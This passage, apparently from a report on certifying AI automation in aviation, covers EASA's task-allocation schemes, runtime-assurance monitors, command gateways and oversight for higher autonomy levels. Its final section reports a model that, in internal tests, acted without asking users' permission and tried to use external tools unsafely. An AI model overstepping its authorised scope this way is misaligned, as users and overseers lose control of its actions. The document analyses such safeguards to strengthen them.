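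HF-07 is harder still to demonstrate. EASA suggests that the system could recognise a time-critical situation from the phase of flight, the rate at which the operator is using the system, or stress in the operator's voice. But it also says a decision can be judged only by the information the operator had and the goals they were balancing. An authority would need test cases in which experts agree a decision was poor, and others in which an unusual decision was right. A system that interrupts a pilot who has made the right decision could cause the error it is supposed to prevent.

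A changing pattern complicates the diagnosis described in the guidance for HF-06. EASA expects the system to diagnose problems within its current pattern rather than monitor everything. The system should recognise whether it has stopped working, is producing bad output, or is using unreliable information. If the automation returns the flaps to the pilot because the flaps are responding slowly, they are then outside its pattern, even though it has more information about the fault than the pilot does. A manufacturer would need to specify that the system passes its diagnosis to the pilot along with the task.

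EASA acknowledges that abnormal situations cover a broad range of scenarios that "may not be definable in advance", so a manufacturer can hardly test a system in all of them. The manufacturer can show that the system always stays within certain limits and always alerts the pilot when it cannot handle a situation, but this is weaker than showing that the system will choose a good allocation pattern.

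### The proposal of November 2025

The guidance is not binding. EASA intended it as a basis for formal rules, and on 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal for them, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA wrote in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers human factors and applies to Level 1 and Level 2. The public had three months to comment. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

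Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, citing the regulatory affairs team at the training company CAE, describes the requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. They do not amend the existing rules for each sector. If this continues, a cockpit system with a dynamic pattern would have to meet both CS 25.1302 as it stands and the new specifications.

EASA does not use the terms "allocation scheme" or "allocation pattern" in its public summary of the proposal or in the paper about its work that it prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Both documents are general, so the omission does not show that EASA has dropped the distinction. In the conference paper, EASA still describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a dynamic pattern,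 they would have to ask this about every role the pilot might be given.

In September 2026, the notice was still a proposal. EASA had also released a draft third issue of its guidance, with comments invited until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A manufacturer applying now for approval of a Level 2B system would therefore have to agree many details with EASA for its own project.

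### Guidance for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long reviewed how applicants allocate functions between operators and machines. Under its staff review guidance, NUREG-0711, applicants first identify the functions the plant needs for safety and then allocate them. The current revision dates from 2012, but *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* traces the guidance's main technical basis for allocation to a 1983 report, written when control rooms had little automation that could change its own role.

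The review describes two later reports on adaptive automation. One found potential benefits for performance, awareness and workload, but a lack of detailed guidance on designing and evaluating such systems. The other, the evaluation of NRC guidance mentioned earlier, found gaps on system configurations, triggers and operator roles. In EASA's terms, these are the permitted patterns, the reasons for a reallocation and the tasks left to the operator, which are the main things an authority would have to examine in a dynamic pattern. A regulator would have little evidence for a standard to fill these gaps, since O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment on how adaptive automation affects the handling of failures.

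Some safety functions in a nuclear plant need neither an operator nor automation, an option that aviation mostly lacks. In a large light water reactor, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor gets hotter. A draft rule that the NRC introduced in October 2024 would require applicants to document how they allocate safety functions among such inherent characteristics, passive features and active systems. Some researchers also want reviewers to assess whether a plant stays safe when its operators perform badly.

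Aircraft designers could apply that last test by asking, for each task in the scheme, whether the aircraft would remain safe if nobody did the task for a minute. Tasks that pass could move between pilot and automation with little risk, because a missed handover would do no harm before someone noticed. Setting the thrust on final approach would fail the test, as the Asiana accident shows.

### Whether an authority could approve one now

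No Level 2B system appears to be in airline service. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (January 2025) stated that civil aviation had no AI-based system that shared tasks autonomously with people and could negotiate, change priorities and start tasks on its own initiative. It placed the critical threshold between Levels 2A and 2B, and described prototypes that help pilots after a sudden shock or suggest another airport in severe weather. In its September 2026 paper, EASA names no approved Level 2B system and expects near-term uses of AI to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

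Supporters of dynamic patterns can still argue that these can be certified within a fixed scheme. The scheme makes the number of patterns finite, rules can reduce that number to a few, and a proof can guarantee that each task has one holder no matter how the system decides when to reassign it. EASA has written objectives for Level 2B, so it evidently considers approval possible in principle.

Opponents can quote the same guidance. EASA warns that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives, and says the complexity of human-AI teams is not yet fully understood. It lists what manufacturers are to demonstrate, but for the most difficult objectives it gives only anticipated ways of doing so.

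Engineers could model and check the reallocation mechanism with existing methods, as supporters argue, but opponents are right that no proof can show that a pilot will notice an unexpected handover. No published test of a dynamic pattern has followed professional crews long enough to show this either. An authority could reasonably begin with a small scheme of tasks that are safe to leave undone for a while, such as reading checklists or looking up weather at other airports. It would have much less reason to accept a scheme that could unexpectedly reassign control of the flaps or thrust near the ground.

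## How the scheme is kept fixed

A small scheme limits the risk only if it stays small. EASA says that the scheme is fixed at Levels 2A and 2B but gives little reasoning, so the argument in the next two paragraphs is a reconstruction.

With a dynamic pattern, nobody can say in advance which tasks the altitude system will have when it makes a mistake, but they will all be among the four in its scheme. Engineers can examine what happens if the automation does any of these in the worst way at the worst moment, without having to consider whether it might also lower the landing gear, shut off the fuel or give a controller false information over the radio. If the scheme could grow in flight, they could never finish listing the failures to examine.

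A fixed scheme also settles how much evidence the authority will demand, because that depends on the harm a failure could do. EASA has little experience of machine learning so far, so at first it will accept it in aircraft equipment only below assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding. If a model learned from unlabelled data, EASA will accept it only at level D. If a system approved at level C later acquired a task whose failure could destroy the aircraft, that task would need level A evidence, which nobody would have produced.

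### Keeping other controls out of reach

The simplest way to enforce the boundary is to leave out the connection. If no wire or data link runs from the altitude system to the landing gear, the system cannot move the gear. Where several systems share a data network, engineers can instead put a software gateway between the automation and the aircraft's controls. The gateway holds a list of permitted commands and rejects all others.

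The gateway has to be separate from the learned model. If the model decided which commands were permitted, the boundary would be only as reliable as the component it was meant to limit. Engineers also have to test the gateway thoroughly, but this is much easier than testing the model because the gateway only compares commands with a list.

A gateway does not check whether the automation performs its permitted tasks well. For example, the altitude system could stall the aircraft by leaving the thrust at idle, without sending a forbidden command.

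### Runtime assurance

Engineers can limit that danger with runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor watches an unverified system and switches to a simpler one when it misbehaves. The current edition of ASTM's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes the method mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but it may also apply to crewed ones. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha discussed for aerospace in 2001. In that design, a simple, verifiable controller backs up a more capable one that engineers cannot verify.

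ASTM calls the unverified part the complex function and surrounds it with four verified components. An input manager checks the incoming data. A safety monitor continuously compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or of the complex function, with set limits. A recovery function produces commands that keep the aircraft safe, and a switch passes on commands from whichever function the monitor selects. The switch must take commands from exactly one source at all times, much as EASA allows only one holder per task.

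The monitor uses two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of the safe region, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit, the trigger threshold, must leave enough time for recovery. Suppose the lowest safe speed is 130 knots and the aircraft can lose 3 knots a second. If detecting the problem, switching and restoring the thrust take a total of 4 seconds, the aircraft can lose 12 knots in that time, so the threshold must be at least 142 knots. A designer would add a margin, but too high a threshold causes false alarms. ASTM also warns designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

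The protection works only where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. If M is the set of conditions in which the monitors work and R the set in which the recovery functions work, the coverage is their overlap, M ∩ R. For example, if the monitor works from 500 to 41,000 feet and the recovery function from 1,000 to 35,000 feet, the coverage is 1,000 to 35,000 feet. Below 1,000 feet, the designer must either develop another recovery function or keep the complex function switched off. If the complex function is off, its tasks would remain in the scheme, but they could not be in the automation's pattern at that height.

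Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these three parts need the assurance level that the complex function's job would have required, and they need to be independent of that function. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents in engineering, cites work by Liu and Ma on digital control systems in nuclear plants. The main common-cause concern in those systems is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A monitor that shared code with the altitude system could likewise fail when that system does.

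ASTM's examples give the pilot opposite roles. In one, a ground-avoidance system like those the US Air Force has installed on F-16s, the pilot is the unverified function and an autopilot performs the recovery. In another, by Mike Vukas of the FAA, a verified recovery function backs up a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot is the second backup. ASTM requires a recovery function's output to be available the moment the monitor selects it, and a pilot who has been out of the loop for an hour may not be ready that quickly.

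Recovery changes the allocation pattern only if the pilot takes over the thrust, and the pilot has to notice this reallocation. If a simpler automatic controller takes over instead, the automation still has the task, so the pattern stays the same.

### A request for the landing gear

Suppose the altitude system has all four of its tasks during a descent, and the aircraft is too high and too fast. The system calculates that lowering the landing gear early would add enough drag to get back to the planned path. The gear is outside its scheme. A well-designed system would handle the request like this:

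1. The automation sends a request to lower the gear.
2. The gateway finds no such command on its list, rejects the request and records it. The gear does not move.
3. The display tells the pilot that the aircraft cannot regain the planned path with the drag now available, and that the gear is the pilot's task.
4. The pilot lowers the gear, asks the controller for a longer route or abandons the approach.
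5. The automation continues with its own four tasks, using the gear's actual position.

Neither the scheme nor the pattern has changed. If the automation kept flying as if the gear were down, the speed would rise past the trigger threshold, and the monitor would switch to the recovery function.

The pilot might want to answer "yes, you do it", but the pilot's consent is not enough to let the automation operate the gear. Nobody has examined what happens when this automation does so, and a busy pilot cannot do that analysis during a descent. Consent could be enough for a task within the scheme.

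Under this restriction, the automation cannot lower the landing gear even if the pilot has lost consciousness and the aircraft has to land. A manufacturer that wants the system to land the aircraft in such an emergency has to include the gear in the scheme from the start and test it, as EASA's Proxima example would require.

The boundary also does not cover advice. If the display recommends lowering the gear and the pilot complies without checking, the automation has influenced a task it could not perform. Operators may follow wrong advice, as Manzey's students did, so a manufacturer should include recommendations in the safety analysis even when the recommended action is outside the scheme.

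### Effects beyond the listed tasks

A permitted task can also affect parts of the flight that are not in the scheme. Thrust changes the aircraft's altitude, but also its speed, fuel consumption, noise on the ground and distance from the aircraft ahead. On many airliners, hot air from the engines keeps ice off the wings, and the supply can become too weak at idle. An altitude system that reduces thrust to idle could therefore weaken the ice protection, even with no access to it.

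The analysis can therefore stop at the boundary for the automation's commands, but not for their consequences. Engineers do not have to ask what happens if the automation switches off the ice protection, but they still have to ask how each thrust setting affects the ice protection. The scheme limits the starting points to a finite list, but engineers have to trace the effects of each one through the rest of the aircraft.

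Runtime assurance can help here because the monitor may watch the aircraft as a whole. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of an uncrewed cargo aircraft whose monitor enforces a geofence, a boundary on the map. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, whichever task took it there, the monitor ends the flight to keep it from passing over a populated area. But a monitor can check only effects that a designer thought of and the aircraft can measure.

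Two systems can also interfere with each other while each stays within its own scheme. ASTM permits several runtime assurance systems on one aircraft if they do not compete to produce the same output. A system that sets the thrust and another that raises or lowers the nose meet this condition because they send different commands. But both change the airspeed, so the manufacturer would have to analyse them together.

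### When the scheme changes

A scheme that is fixed during a flight can still change between flights. A manufacturer may release new software or add a function, and some models can go on learning in service. These changes affect the scheme and its evidence differently, as the altitude system illustrates:

| Change | Tasks in the scheme | Evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model that sets the thrust | The same four | Tests of how it sets the thrust; what crews expect it to do |
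| The model keeps learning in service | The same four, if the limits are outside the model | The same evidence, possibly after every flight |
| New gateway software | The same four, if the gateway works | Tests showing that it rejects all other commands |
| Landing gear added | Five | Hazard analysis, permitted patterns, crew training, monitor coverage |

Adding the gear requires a new approval because a fifth task that can move freely adds 16 patterns and 752 changes between patterns that nobody has examined. The manufacturer can reuse its analysis of the original four tasks on their own, but not the assumption that the pilot always operates the gear. That assumption may have justified other decisions, such as how much the pilot can handle during an approach.

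An update that does not change the list may still invalidate the evidence. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and includes change management in the evidence authorities should consider. It also suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for. A manufacturer with a precise scheme can answer most of that question from the list.

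The manufacturer needs such a record to notice that the scheme has changed. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out that EASA sets objectives for documenting a system but does not specify the tools or processes. They propose writing the concept of operations in five steps, which include describing the current system, justifying each change and defining the allocation pattern. A reviewer who compared the old and new versions could see that a task had moved from "pilot only" to "either".

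The European rules for air traffic control define a functional system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment, so even a new procedure can count as a change to the system. The authority approves the complete change. If a provider let existing software issue instructions that controllers used to issue, it would be changing the functional system even if it altered no code.

ASTM is more permissive than EASA about changes to the model. One aim of the 2021 standard is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The reasoning is that safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which stay the same. In Vukas's example, the autopilot even continues to learn in flight, which EASA's 2024 guidance excludes.

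ASTM's approach suits an update that makes the automation set the thrust more smoothly within the same bounds, but not one that adds a new task, because the existing monitor may have no limits for that task and the recovery function may have no safe response. The approach also leaves out the crew. An updated system could stay within every bound and still behave differently from the one pilots trained on, so an authority would have reason to review how predictable it is even if the monitor had not changed.

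### Level 3 in EASA's 2026 draft

EASA published Proposed Issue 03, the draft third issue of the guidance, on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA says that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the end user is present only remotely or not at all. EASA offers the draft as a download, but the details below come second-hand from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the draft's opening chapters.

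According to the post, the draft describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

Remote oversight depends on alerts, because a person who is not following the flight will not notice a fault the system fails to report and will need time to understand one it does report. Delegated oversight resembles ASTM's safety monitor, but replacing a watchful human takes more than comparing a speed with a threshold. An oversight system that had to judge whether a decision was sensible might also need machine learning, and would then raise the same questions as the system it oversees.

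Neither the blog post nor EASA's announcement mentions allocation schemes, so it is unclear from them whether EASA wants the scheme to stay fixed at Level 3. The 2024 definition would be hard to apply at Level 3B because, with no operator involved, no task could go to "either" party. The automation would have all of its tasks all the time, so the pattern could not vary. A fixed list of what the automation may do would still matter, arguably more, because nobody would be there to stop it.

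The post gives some support to the reconstruction at the start of this section. It reports EASA's view that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, and that the aim should be to bound the uncertainty. It also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Lowering the level could let manufacturers include more demanding tasks in a scheme.

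### General-purpose AI

Critics can object that a fixed list of tasks wastes the versatility of general-purpose AI. A large language model can summarise a weather report, translate a controller's instruction and suggest how to handle an unusual fault, and its users will think of tasks that its designers did not. A manufacturer that lists only narrow tasks loses most of this versatility, while a broad entry such as "assist the pilot" keeps it but makes the scheme too vague to analyse.

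The objection is strongest in emergencies. The crew of the DC-10 near Sioux City lost their normal flight controls and steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, a use of the throttles that no designer had listed. An automated system restricted to the uses its designers had foreseen could not have done this.

A manufacturer can answer part of the objection by listing controls instead of purposes. An aircraft has a finite number of controls, and engineers can put limits on each, even though people may find endless uses for the throttles. The automation could then use thrust for an unforeseen purpose, as long as the aircraft stayed within its bounds. *GURU* takes a related approach by placing a rules engine between learned agents and validated tools, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm.

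*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the Simplex principle to systems built with foundation models, the large models behind much general-purpose AI. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe, or make it safe again, once nobody can justify relying on the advanced controller, so it does not need to match the advanced controller's abilities.

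This works for flying, where a simple controller can level the wings and hold a safe speed. It works less well for a task such as negotiating a new route by radio, because no simple, verified controller can finish the conversation, so either the pilot takes over or the radio goes silent. The critics are therefore right that a fixed list has drawbacks, and these are greatest for work with language. According to the blog post, EASA's draft includes large language models under strict limits on criticality but treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present.

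### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files or booking travel. Its permissions resemble an allocation scheme because they limit which tasks it can take on, while the tasks it has at the moment are the allocation pattern.

The comparison is imperfect because permissions often name tools instead of tasks. A web browser is one entry on the list but can be used for many tasks. Some limits may also be only instructions, which the model may not follow.

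In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and had sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation.

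The model in the altitude system has no connection to the landing gear, so the system's designers do not have to rely on it to leave the gear alone. A company that uses agents can get some of the same protection by giving them only the accounts a job requires, and by having separate software hold consequential actions until a person approves them. The agents will then do less on their own, and people will have more requests to review.
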